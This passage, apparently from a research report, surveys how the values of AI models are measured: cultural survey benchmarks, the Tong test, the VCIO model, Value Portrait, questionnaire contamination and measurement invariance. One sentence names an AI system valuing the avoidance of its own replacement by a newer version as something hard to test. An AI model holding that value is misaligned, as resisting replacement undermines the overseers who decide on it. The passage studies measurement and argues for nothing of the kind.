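Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of people who give answer i, and q<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gives it. By this measure, the second model's answers are far closer to those of the country's people.

Johnson, who proposed the MaSH Loops, built her World Values Benchmark to compare distributions in this way. The benchmark uses likelihood scoring, which is based on the probability a model assigns to each possible survey answer rather than on a single reply. It rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, averages them over several wordings of the question, and then corrects for bias towards particular answer wordings. Finally, it compares the result with the distribution of answers in each country.

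Johnson tested the benchmark on PaLM, a Google model from 2022. On a question about not wanting homosexuals as neighbours, PaLM's answers were closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. This result comes from one question put to an older model, and the word "not" in the question may have affected the answers, as negation did with LaMDA's answers about family.

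Matching a distribution is not always the right goal. If a model copied the divided country in the table exactly, 45 per cent of its users would get the answer that the act is never justified and 45 per cent that it always is, apparently at random. That would help a researcher simulate a survey, but would hardly help a user who wants advice. Libovický also warns that comparing answers one question at a time can overestimate agreement. For example, a model might match a country's answers on religion and on divorce, but combine strict answers on one with relaxed answers on the other in a way that few people there do.

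### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

Researchers can also compare a model with individual people instead of a national average. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) did this in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, using responses from the 50,116 people who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024, in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose this survey partly because models' training data probably includes the questions and results of the more famous World Values Survey.

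Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek answered each question 20 times, and the researchers kept the most frequent answer. The 47 questions include 21 of Schwartz's portraits, along with opinions on matters such as trust, climate change and same-sex couples. For each question, the agreement between a person and a model is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

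If a person picks 2 and a model picks 4 on a five-point scale, the agreement is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The researchers averaged this over the questions that all ten models answered, and then over people. Average agreement ranged from 0.581, for both GPT-5.5 and one setting of Mistral Medium 3.5, to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7.

These figures look better than they are, because a score well above 0.5 can mean very little. Two respondents who pick at random from five options are 1.6 points apart on average, which gives an agreement of 0.68. Six of the ten models scored below that. The 0.68 figure is only a rough guide, since people don't answer surveys at random.

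A model can also score well by choosing the midpoint of the five-point scale, which is never more than two points from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the two highest scores, tended to choose the midpoint. Their scores may therefore reflect caution more than shared values.

The differences between groups of people are more informative, because the same groups tended to score above or below average whichever model the researchers used. The table gives the difference in average agreement for some of the groups they compared.

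| Comparison | Higher agreement | Lower agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Religion | Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| Household finances | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Gender | Women | Men | 0.010 |

Agreement was also higher among people with more education, particularly those with doctorates, and among people with higher incomes, white-collar jobs or an interest in politics. It was lower among religious people. The models were closest to people in Scandinavia and central Europe and furthest from those in some Balkan and Baltic countries. But the differences are modest, and even the one between Sweden and Bulgaria is less than half a step on a five-point scale.

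Some of these differences may concern opinions more than values. Several questions are about gender equality and same-sex couples, and most models either refused to answer them or supported equal rights. Wightman and colleagues suggest that people with traditional views on these subjects may account for the lower agreement among religious respondents and among men.

In the same study, a person's country explained between 7.3 and 27.8 per cent of the variation in individual agreement, depending on the model. A national average therefore leaves out at least 72 per cent of the variation, which is between people in the same country. For most models, country explained even less when the researchers used only Schwartz's portraits, so nations seem to differ more in their opinions on current issues than in these abstract values.

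Differences between countries in agreement with the models hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. Swedes, for example, probably don't agree more with the models only because more of them are well educated or well off. Country and personal characteristics together explained more than either did alone, up to 42.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, so a tester who wants to know whom a model agrees with needs data on both.

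### Scenarios in place of survey questions

Survey questions measure stated values, and they may have appeared in the models' training data. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 new scenarios, written with the help of a language model, that each offer two legitimate courses of action. In an invented example, a young man wants to leave the family shop to study music, and the model has to recommend that he follow either his parents' wishes or his own.

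The scenarios cover two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use to compare countries. One runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedient to emancipative values, which include autonomy, equality and having a say in decisions. A model's score is the share of its choices that are secular on the first axis and emancipative on the second.

Across 20 models, the overall scores ranged from 0.551 to 0.839. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second on both axes in each of four roles, but models in the middle of the ranking often moved nine or more places from one role to another. On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option 79.7 per cent of the time when they judged somebody else's behaviour, 66.9 per cent when they gave advice, and 57.3 per cent when they acted as an agent. Some of this difference may come from the scenarios, which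 were different for each role. To isolate the effect of the role, a tester would have to give a model the same dilemma in all four roles.

The order of the options is another weakness. Didenko and colleagues could automatically identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 items, and it came second in 129 of them. The order stayed the same throughout the main test, so a model that favours second options, as Llama-3-8B did in another study, would look more secular and emancipative than it is. The researchers report that a pilot found no substantial order effects, but they have no record of the pilot's size or which models it included.

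GYROval also can't show which society a model agrees with, because no people have answered its scenarios. The researchers decline to put the models on Inglehart and Welzel's map of countries, since positions on that map come from survey answers, not shares of choices. A model that scores 0.8 chose the secular or emancipative option more often than one that scores 0.6, but its score doesn't show whether it is more secular than the average Dane.

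### The language of the prompt

Wightman and colleagues questioned the models only in English, but Bulgarians often talk to chatbots in Bulgarian. If models answer differently in Bulgarian, their lower agreement with Bulgarians may not reflect the answers users in Bulgaria get.

The evidence on how much language matters is mixed. In GYROval, 11 of the models also answered a Russian translation of every scenario. Their scores moved by an average of only 0.029 on the obedient–emancipative axis and 0.036 on the sacred–secular axis, and the rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.90 and 0.79. In an earlier study by Didenko and others, which used short questions without a detailed situation in five languages, changing the language often made more difference than changing the model. GYROval suggests that its more detailed scenarios make the answers more stable. This is plausible, but the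 two studies also used different value schemes and different models.

Even when the language of a question changes a model's answers, it may not bring them closer to the values of the people who speak it. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's moral and civic judgements in several languages with survey data from many countries. The answers varied with the language but did not reproduce the moral differences between nations.

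One reason may be that models learn from a very uneven mix of languages. More than 93 per cent of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was in English. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports how a 2021 version of GPT-3 summarised texts from several cultures. The model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, as a case for controlling immigration. It better preserved the values in United Nations documents, which many countries had negotiated. The study is exploratory and its model is long out of date, but it shows that a model can replace a society's values with others even when the text it is summarising states the original values clearly.

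Language is also a poor stand-in for country because many countries share a language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) helps to separate the two with a design that covers 13 countries and seven languages, and tests whether naming a country in the prompt moves a model's answers towards those of people who live there. Argentina, Colombia and Mexico share Spanish, so if a model answers the same Spanish questions differently for the three countries, the difference must come from the country's name, not the language.

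A model that can imitate Mexicans when asked may not reflect their values in its answers to prompts that don't mention Mexico. To find out what answers Mexican users get, a tester should write prompts as those users would, in Spanish and without naming the country, and compare the model's answers with the full range of answers from Mexican respondents. This comparison does not establish who should decide whether a model ought to match that population.

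## The Tong test: one scale from survival to group values

The Tong test puts an AI system's own values and its social values on a single scale, with survival at the bottom and the good of a group at the top. Most tests measure the two separately. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed the test as a way to evaluate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can cope with whatever its surroundings demand instead of a fixed list of tasks. "Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general".

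Peng and colleagues argue that no number of tasks makes a system general, because if 100 aren't enough, 101 won't be either. This reasoning is flawed, because it would also prove that no number of grains makes a heap. But they are right that nobody can write rules in advance for everything that happens in a house. A household robot might come across a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside some spilt coffee, or a small child who wants sharp scissors. They argue that a system has to set its own tasks to handle such cases, and that its values determine which tasks it sets.

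### Ability and value

The Tong test describes an agent with two systems, U for ability and V for value. The U system is the agent's understanding of physical and social rules. It has five dimensions: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each dimension has five levels of difficulty, which the researchers based on milestones in child development, expert judgement and the way AI has developed.

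The V system contains the values that drive the agent's self-chosen behaviour. In reinforcement learning, "value" means the reward an agent expects from a situation. Peng and colleagues use the word more broadly, for preferences that need not change with the task, such as tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition.

Values give the agent a goal, and the rules of the world limit how it can reach that goal. In one of the paper's examples, hunger makes a monkey want bananas. Gravity prevents it from jumping two metres to pick one, so it climbs the tree.

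V also has five levels, which run from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to group values. The bottom of the scale therefore covers own values and the top covers social values. Emotional values could be either, since an agent might care about its own comfort or somebody else's distress.

*A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives more examples in a later version of the theory, which has three tiers instead of five levels. Yujia Peng, Yizhou Wang and Song-Chun Zhu, who helped design the original Tong test, co-wrote the paper.

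| Tier | What the values concern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | The individual | Health, safety, satiety, pleasure, comfort, cleanliness |
| V+ | Relations between individuals | Recognition, privacy, belonging, reputation, etiquette, responsibility |
| V++ | The group | Democracy, civilisation, the rule of law |

### A cup at the edge of a table

Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair of sets of situations, T = (φ<sub>initial</sub>, φ<sub>target</sub>). Each set contains every situation s that has certain features:

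φ = {s | f<sub>i</sub>(s) = t<sub>i</sub>, i = 1, 2, …, k}

Here f<sub>i</sub> measures a feature, such as the distance between two objects, and t<sub>i</sub> is the required result. In the paper's example of a value test, a cup is dangerously close to the edge of a table. The initial set contains every room with such a cup, whatever the furniture looks like, and the target set contains every room where the cup is somewhere safe. A program can therefore generate any number of different rooms for the same task.

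The tester gives the agent a target in an ability test, but in a value test she sets up only the initial situation and observes which target the agent chooses.

1. The platform generates a new room, so that the agent can't have practised in it.
2. The agent enters the room without a clearly stated goal.
3. The tester records which tasks it sets itself and whether it carries them out.
4. She infers a value from each task. If the agent moves the cup to a safer place, this counts as evidence that it values safety.
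5. The highest level of task that the agent completes becomes its value level.

The final result has six parts, one for value and one for each of the five abilities. The researchers suggest that cleaning a table might require vision at level 2, motor skills and reasoning at level 3, and value at level 2. An agent that completed this task, but none with a higher value level, would have a value level of 2.

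This design has an advantage over agent tests that begin every task with a request, because an agent that moves the cup can't just be obeying an order. But an agent built on a language model still needs some input, such as a description of the room and a list of possible actions. If the description includes the fact that a cup is about to fall, that is close to an instruction to move it.

### Why an agent might leave the cup

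An agent may leave the cup because it doesn't care about safety, but it may also fail to see the cup, not realise that it could fall, or be unable to pick it up. If these steps are independent, the chance that it moves the cup is

P(moves) = P(sees) × P(understands) × P(chooses) × P(succeeds)

Suppose an agent always chooses to prevent accidents, but sees the cup 80 per cent of the time, understands the danger in 90 per cent of those cases and succeeds in half of its attempts. It moves the cup in 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 36 per cent of trials. An agent with perfect abilities that chooses to act only 36 per cent of the time gets the same result.

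To distinguish them, the tester can repeat the trials with the instruction "Make sure that nothing in this room falls." The clumsy agent still succeeds about 36 per cent of the time, while the indifferent one succeeds every time. Dividing the rate without the instruction by the rate with it gives 1 for the clumsy agent and 0.36 for the indifferent one. The instruction may also make an agent look around more carefully, so the ratio is only a rough measure of how much it cares. The platform could help, because Peng and colleagues designed it to supply any abilities that a model lacks. If every agent can see and handle objects reliably, a cup left at the edge is better evidence about an agent's values.

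Another possibility is that the agent cares about safety but ranks something else higher. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built an agent called ValuePlanner that faces such choices in a simulated home with no external goal. It might have to decide, for example, whether to steady a vase or clear up some waste first. The researchers give the agent a weight w<sub>i</sub> for each of seven values. A language model proposes goals that should produce the largest weighted gain, and a planning program works out the steps. The gain from an act is

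Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> ΔV<sub>i</sub>

where ΔV<sub>i</sub> is how much the act improves the situation with respect to value i. Suppose that steadying the vase improves the security of the home by 3 and clearing the waste improves stewardship, or care for the home, by 2.

| | Weight of security | Weight of stewardship | Gain from vase | Gain from waste | Does first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
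| First agent | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Steadies the vase |
| Second agent | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | Clears the waste |

The second agent also values security, but a tester who stopped watching after its first act would miss this. ValuePlanner's values are assigned, so it can't show what an ordinary model values. It could still help check the Tong test, because a tester who didn't know the weights could try to infer them from the agent's behaviour.

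If an agent does move the cup, its motive is also unclear. It may want to protect itself from broken glass, protect the family, or put things in the middle of tables. The first motive belongs at the bottom of the scale and the second higher up, so the same act could count towards different levels. To tell these motives apart, a tester could put the cup in a room that only the agent uses, then in a toddler's playroom, and then replace it with a plastic cup that can't break. An agent that moves the cup only in the playroom is probably concerned about the child.

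### Whether the levels are cumulative

Recording only the highest level makes sense if an agent that reaches a level has also reached those below it. This is plausible for many abilities, since an agent that can pour a glass of water can presumably also lift the jug, but it is less plausible for values.

Five levels, each passed or failed, allow 32 patterns of results, only six of which are cumulative (no levels passed, the first only, the first two, and so on). A value level of 5 could stand for any of 16 patterns.

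| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Recorded level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 5 |
| Second agent | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 5 |
| Third agent | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 4 |

The second agent gets a higher value level than the third, although it passed only one level and the third passed four.

The idea of cumulative values resembles psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which Peng and colleagues cite as a source. In that hierarchy, people generally attend to higher needs once they have largely satisfied the lower ones. The three tiers proposed by He and colleagues rest on a similar assumption. But the order can't hold for every person or act, since hunger strikers give up food for a political cause.

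Schwartz, whom Peng and colleagues also cite, arranged values on a circle instead of a ladder. On his circle, power and achievement conflict with benevolence and universalism, so an agent that pursues the second pair has different priorities from one that pursues the first, but isn't more advanced. Peng and colleagues partly allow for this by giving each agent its own preferences, so that one may put wealth before health and another the reverse, but a single level can't record that difference.

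Moving the cup doesn't show the agent's priorities either, because the agent gives up almost nothing by doing it. A better scene would force a choice, for example between recharging a nearly empty battery in the next room and stopping the cup from falling on a sleeping child. The agent's choice would show which it puts first. Two agents could both reach level 5 in separate scenes and still make opposite choices in this one.

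Testers can check whether the levels are cumulative by running many agents on all five and counting how many results fit one of the six cumulative patterns. If passing each level were an independent coin toss, about 19 per cent would fit. A much higher percentage would support the single scale, unless it arose only because the higher levels had harder tasks.

### Survival needs in a machine

Peng and colleagues want separate systems to regulate what an AGI does. They also want its values to have the same basic dimensions as people's, so that it can learn human preferences from relatively few interactions. But a household robot doesn't get hungry, and if it recharges its battery only to finish the washing-up, survival is a means to that end rather than one of its own values.

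ValuePlanner's simulated agent has levels of energy and satiety, and it meets its need for physical security by eating and resting. Researchers programmed this need, so the agent's efforts to meet it are no evidence of whether other machines value survival.

The highest-level rule also creates a dilemma in scoring robots that are indifferent to survival. Such a robot can still reach level 5, which seems reasonable for a machine that serves people, but this means the higher levels don't depend on the lower ones. If the test required an agent to pass every lower level first, the same robot would score 0, however well it looked after the family.

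Group values are also hard to test in a home. Zhang and colleagues adapted Schwartz's ten values for ValuePlanner but left out power, tradition and universalism because they found no natural place for them in the daily life of an agent living alone. They also merged benevolence and conformity into stewardship because the agent had nobody else to help or offend. A home with other people would allow better tests of social values but still offer few chances to show concern for democracy or the rule of law.

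### Goertzel and Novella's criticisms

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the test reasonable in an interview for Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), but described it as a test of "human-capable AGI" rather than AGI in general. He also doubted that a single litmus test is meaningful, because general intelligence has many dimensions and can be measured in many ways. He thought standard environments were useful as long as nobody treated them as definitive measures.

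The Tong test partly avoids Goertzel's objection by giving six results instead of one. The objection applies more strongly to the value level, which combines quite different priorities into a single number.

The neurologist Steven Novella objected in *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) that the proposal was not exactly an operational test. For example, an agent's value level depends on how often it must complete a task to pass. Suppose an agent accidentally does something that looks like a level 5 task in 5 per cent of scenes. Over 20 scenes, it has a 64 per cent chance of reaching level 5 if one success is enough (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>), but practically no chance if it needs ten.

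Novella would also add a test of theory of mind, the understanding that others have their own thoughts and feelings. Peng and colleagues had already listed theory of mind as something their platform could test, and He and colleagues include it in their description of an agent's cognitive architecture.

His last objection is that a narrow AI with enough power and training data could pass any such test by mimicry, so evaluators also need to know how the system works. This matters a great deal for his question of whether a machine is conscious, but less for a test of priorities. If an agent protects people in every new situation, even when doing so leaves it worse off, it has that priority in practice, whether or not it is imitating someone. But it might behave this way only in scenes that resemble its training data, and testing it in new rooms partly guards against that.

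*Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions neither critic but describes working tests with scoring rules. Those tests measure how well agents perform set tasks, so Novella's objection still applies to values.

### What exists in late 2026

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), where much of this work takes place, launched the Tong test platform in April 2025 and its website in March 2026. According to BIGAI's *Latest Updates*, a related Beijing standard took effect on 1 September 2026. The standard covers tests of general AI's visual abilities in home environments but not tests of its values.

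To find suitable tasks, Peng, He and colleagues had parents rate children aged three to six on 124 behaviours, from −2 (can't do it at all) to 2 (can do it fully), and received 333 valid replies. In one item, much like the cup scene, parents rated whether the child would warn a parent who is carrying a pile of books and can't see a puddle on the floor.

A factor analysis of the ratings supported three dimensions: cognitive reasoning, motor control and social interaction. Values did not form a separate dimension, whereas the Tong test treats them as one. Noticing chores that need doing and comforting others both belonged to social interaction. This is weak evidence against a separate value dimension in machines, because the ratings are parents' opinions of children. The sample is also small for 124 behaviours, since the common rule of five respondents per variable would require 620.

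The researchers then tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on eight household tasks in a simulated home. Six-year-olds averaged more than 50 out of 100 on every task. Some of the models matched them at packing a suitcase, but all four did worse on most other tasks. The comparison is rough because the children's scores came mainly from parents' judgements, while the models had to carry out the tasks.

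BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* ranks newer models on the same kinds of task. The table gives the average over all eight tasks and the scores for three of them.

| Model | Average | Selecting gifts | Tidying rooms | Understanding buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.53 | 68.1 | 22.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.05 | 68.2 | 23.2 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 22.88 | 65.9 | 18.8 | 3.3 |
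| GPT-5 | 21.54 | 69.1 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.52 | 59.7 | 16.1 | 0.0 |

These scores measure ability. *TongSIM* (2025) describes a setup on BIGAI's simulation platform in which each model receives its goal in words, so a high score for tidying doesn't show that the model would tidy up unprompted. Choosing a suitable gift requires some understanding of what another person likes, but a model can have that understanding without caring about the person. The low scores also suggest that these models, all from 2025, would often fail a value test simply because they couldn't carry out the tasks they chose.

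A second leaderboard, in BIGAI's *General Testing*, ranks models on tasks that a program generates for unfamiliar homes. People score 74.74 and the best model, o3, scores 67.70. Neither leaderboard has a score for values, although BIGAI lists value as one of the test's six dimensions.

BIGAI plans to test the orientation, stability and regulation of values. It will use its own dataset to check whether an agent's behaviour is aligned and stays stable when conditions change. A separate test of autonomy will place agents in home scenes where they define their own tasks, which is closer to the original cup example. Peng, He and colleagues leave tests of value orientation to a later stage of their programme and have not yet reported any measurements for that stage.

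The strongest claim that an agent has its own values concerns TongTong, a simulated little girl whose designers gave her a value system to generate her plans and actions. In the 2025 ICLR talk *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Song-Chun Zhu announced that her intelligence had matched that of a three- or four-year-old child on the Tong test. This claim about her overall intelligence doesn't establish which values she puts first, or whether a tester could have inferred them without knowing what her designers had built in.

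## From an abstract value to a valid test item

Before BIGAI or anyone else can score a system on a value such as privacy, someone has to turn that value into a question or scenario with a scoring rule. Researchers call this operationalisation. It involves several choices, and testers who choose differently can give the same system opposite scores.

### From privacy to a number

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) breaks this process into stages with its VCIO (values, criteria, indicators, observables) model. VDE (2022), the German engineering association that helped lead the project, describes the model as a tree with a value at the top. Criteria define what the value requires, indicators are questions about how well a system meets a criterion, and observables are the facts that answer those questions.

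The group worked out the model for transparency, justice and accountability. The table gives an invented example for privacy in the letting chatbot and adds the definition, item and score that a test of behaviour also needs.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Privacy |
| Definition | Personal information reaches only the people its owner would expect to receive it |
| Criterion | The chatbot tells landlords nothing personal that the tenancy does not require |
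| Indicator | How often does it disclose such information when a landlord asks? |
| Observable | Whether its reply contains a fact that the tester planted |
| Item | An applicant's e-mails mention a pregnancy, and the landlord asks whether she plans to have children |
| Score | The share of 200 such conversations without a disclosure |

The definition of a value can determine the test result. Suppose a rental applicant asks the chatbot to send her payslips to the landlord. Sending them counts against the chatbot if privacy means keeping personal information secret, but refusing counts against it if privacy means her control over her own information.

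The score also depends on what counts as a disclosure. Suppose six of the 200 replies state that the applicant is pregnant, and another 14 hint at it by recommending a flat with room for a cot. The chatbot scores 97 per cent if hints don't count as disclosures and 90 per cent if they do. Either score measures only disclosure, so a chatbot that never leaks anything but asks every applicant for her medical history would get 100 per cent.

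The group proposed grading a system from A to G on each of six values, like the energy labels on fridges. The six values, which include privacy, came from an analysis of more than 100 sets of AI ethics guidelines, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung, the foundation that led the project with VDE. VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022) later turned the approach into a specification. The result is a profile, such as "Privacy A, Transparency D" in an example by Hallensleben (2023), who led VDE's work on it. The grades measure how well a system adheres to each value, not which value it prioritises, so a system with an A for both privacy and transparency might favour either one when a rejected applicant asks who got the flat and why.

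### One value in three systems

The proposed label does not depend on where people use a system. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the group dealt with risk separately, in a two-dimensional matrix. This division works if the setting changes only how much a failure matters. For a general-purpose model, the setting also changes what counts as a failure, as these invented privacy indicators show.

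| System | Indicator | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for tenants | How often it passes on what a tenant told it | A landlord asks why the rent was late, and the tenant's messages mention a divorce |
| Coding agent | How often it copies personal data to places where the task does not need them | The quickest way to reproduce a crash is to paste real customer records into a test file |
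| Companion app | How it uses intimate details later | A user confides that he is having an affair, then hands the phone to his sister |

All three systems could run on the same model, yet each item makes sense for only one of them. The same act can even get opposite scores depending on the system. A companion app that remembers a user's miscarriage and asks how she is feeling may be doing what she wants, but a help desk that brings it up when she reports a broken boiler has invaded her privacy.

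A general-purpose model therefore has no single natural privacy test. An average over the three settings depends on the mix of test items. Suppose a model scores 0.95 as a chatbot, 0.80 as a coding agent and 0.50 as a companion. Its average is 0.89 if 80 per cent of the items are for chatbots and the rest are split evenly, but 0.65 if 60 per cent are for companions and the rest are split evenly. Separate scores avoid this problem and are more useful to a buyer, who usually has one setting in mind.

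### Who decides what an item measures

Most test makers ask annotators, either people or language models, which value a text expresses. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues that these labels record what annotators perceive, including their stereotypes. For example, an annotator might label a remark about going to church as tradition even if people who value tradition are no more likely than others to agree with it. The paper suggests checking whether people who hold a value identify with the text.

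The researchers started with about 1.1 million real requests from four sources: the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", the advice column Dear Abby, and two collections of conversations with chatbots. A program first removed unsuitable posts, such as those that were too long. GPT-4o-mini then removed harmful, factual and irrelevant requests and picked those that seemed to involve the widest range of values. Finally, the researchers chose 26 requests from each source by hand.

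| Source | At the start | After first filter | Relevant to values | Most diverse | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 27,766 | 287 | 188 | 150 | 26 |
| Dear Abby | 20,034 | 17,609 | 15,171 | 150 | 26 |
| ShareGPT | 59,000 | 19,000 | 3,000 | 290 | 26 |
| LMSYS | 1,000,000 | 234,000 | 24,000 | 277 | 26 |

GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each of the 104 requests, making 520 request-reply pairs. An average of 46 of the 681 participants rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. The participants also filled in a 21-item version of the portrait questionnaire. A reply counts as linked to a value if its ratings correlate with participants' scores for that value above 0.3 or below -0.3, with p below 0.05. The researchers found 549 such links to Schwartz's ten values. They score a model on a value using only the replies positively linked to it.

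Generating text to express a chosen value worked badly. The researchers first had GPT-4o write 80 replies as a person deeply guided by a named value. Only nine (11 per cent) correlated with the intended value, although 47 correlated with at least one value. Existing labels did no better. In samples of 20 items each from two older datasets, the label matched the correlations for one item from ValueNet and two from FULCRA. For example, ValueNet labels "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" as universalism, but the sentence appealed less to people who scored high on universalism.

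Some of these failures are explained by the small number of raters. With 40 raters per item, as in the check of the older datasets, an item with a true correlation of 0.3 would pass the test only about half the time. Even at that rate, about ten items in each sample should have passed if all the labels had been right and the correlations that strong.

Chance can also create links. With 46 raters, a reply unrelated to a value still has about a 4 per cent chance of passing. Across the 5,200 combinations of reply and value, about 220 would pass even if none of the links were real. The 549 links are far more than that, but a good number may be accidental. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) later checked the links in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They derived the links from four fifths of the participants and found that the remaining fifth identified more with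 replies that matched their own values. This supports the collection as a whole, but it is stronger evidence for an average over many replies than for any single reply.

A correlation can also be hard to interpret because it shows who likes a reply rather than which value the reply expresses. For example, one user asks what to do about feeling lonely, and the reply recommends getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. Liking this reply correlated at −0.34 with benevolence and 0.49 with achievement, even though a reader might label its advice as benevolence.

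This approach can't produce a privacy score yet, because Schwartz's questionnaire has no privacy scale to correlate the replies with. A tester would first need a validated measure of how much people value privacy. For some of a system's own values, such as avoiding replacement by a newer version, it is hard to see which human scores a tester could use.

### Questionnaires that models have read

A published questionnaire may be in a model's training data, along with articles explaining how to score it. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 21 models, using the 40 portraits and three questionnaires about personality and morality.

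| Task | Average model | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a definition of what the item measures |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% | 79% | – |
| Name the dimension an item measures (accuracy from 0 to 1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 for guessing among five |
| Give the answer that earns a target score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 to 2.17 for guessing |

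The researchers conclude that the models are strongly contaminated, especially by the portraits and a popular personality questionnaire. The evidence is good for GPT-5, which reproduced items much better than a definition would, but the average model did no better than the definition. Naming the dimension an item measures is also weak evidence of memory, because it is easy to tell that a portrait of someone who wants to be rich concerns power. The models also hit target scores when instructed to, but this doesn't show whether they adjust their answers without being told to.

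New, unpublished items reduce the risk that a model answers from memory. If a model's profile changes when a tester replaces the portraits with new ones that people answer in the same way, the old profile probably came partly from memory. But a model can still infer what the new items measure.

### Scales that fit people but not models

Even an item that a model has never seen may work differently in models and people. Psychologists test for measurement invariance by fitting the same equation to each group:

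x = τ + λη + ε

In the equation x = τ + λη + ε, η is how much a respondent values something, x is the answer to an item, λ is how strongly the answer depends on the value, τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε is noise. Two groups' average scores are comparable only if λ and τ are the same in both. Suppose the item is a portrait of someone who wants nobody to read their messages. A person and a model both have η = 2 and λ = 1, but τ is 3 for the person and 1 for the model, because the model denies having messages. The person's expected answer is 5 and the model's is 3, although they value privacy equally. If λ were 0 for the model, its answer wouldn't measure how much it values privacy.

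Estimating these numbers requires many respondents who differ from one another. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which evaluated tests of sexism, racism and morality, notes that factor analysis relies on meaningful differences between individuals, and that the assumptions used to validate tests on people are not established for models. Matching people's ranking of values isn't enough either. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) treats the correlations between values as a separate question.

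Song and colleagues tested whether the human structure of values holds outside a questionnaire. Eight open models answered the 40 portraits, and the researchers calculated the probability that each model would write each Value Portrait reply. The value an item targets accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in item scores on the portraits, compared with 23 per cent when values were assigned to items at random. For the reply probabilities, it accounted for about 4 per cent, the same as random assignment. People's ratings of the same replies did show some structure, at 8 per cent compared with 2 per cent for random assignment.

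These models' answers to the portraits are consistent with one another, but the behaviour the portraits are supposed to reflect is not. The probability of a reply also depends on its length and on how ordinary its wording is, and this noise could hide a real pattern in the behaviour. Adjusting for length did not remove the disagreement between the models' questionnaire profiles and their reply probabilities, but that adjustment does not account for wording.

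The structure in the questionnaire answers may come from the wording of the items. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2026) reports that embeddings of the items recover the dimensions about as well as human data do. An embedding program has no values, so finding Schwartz's circle in a model's answers is weak evidence that the model's values have that structure. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that their embedding program matched 77 to 81 per cent of questionnaire items to the right dimension, but only 11 to 26 per cent of the Value Portrait replies.

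### Answers that look good

A model that can identify what an item measures can also identify which answer sounds best. To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote questionnaire items to make their subject less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say." In the personality questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the target dimension fell from 49 to 24 per cent, with a drop in all eight models. In the portraits, it fell only from 53 to 43 per cent, with a drop in five models. But rewriting the portraits reduced the models' accuracy at recognising the value only from 0.70 to 0.63, so the portraits were a weak test of what happens when models can't recognise it.

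Comparing models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions helps show where the pattern comes from. In four such pairs, training raised the share explained by the target value from 42 to 61 per cent for the original portraits, but left it at about 45 per cent for the rewritten ones. Training also raised questionnaire scores for socially approved values in 11 of 12 comparisons. When scores were based on the probabilities of the Value Portrait replies, the same values rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. The models had apparently learned to give approved answers to obvious questions more reliably than to favour the corresponding advice, though four pairs are too few to be sure.

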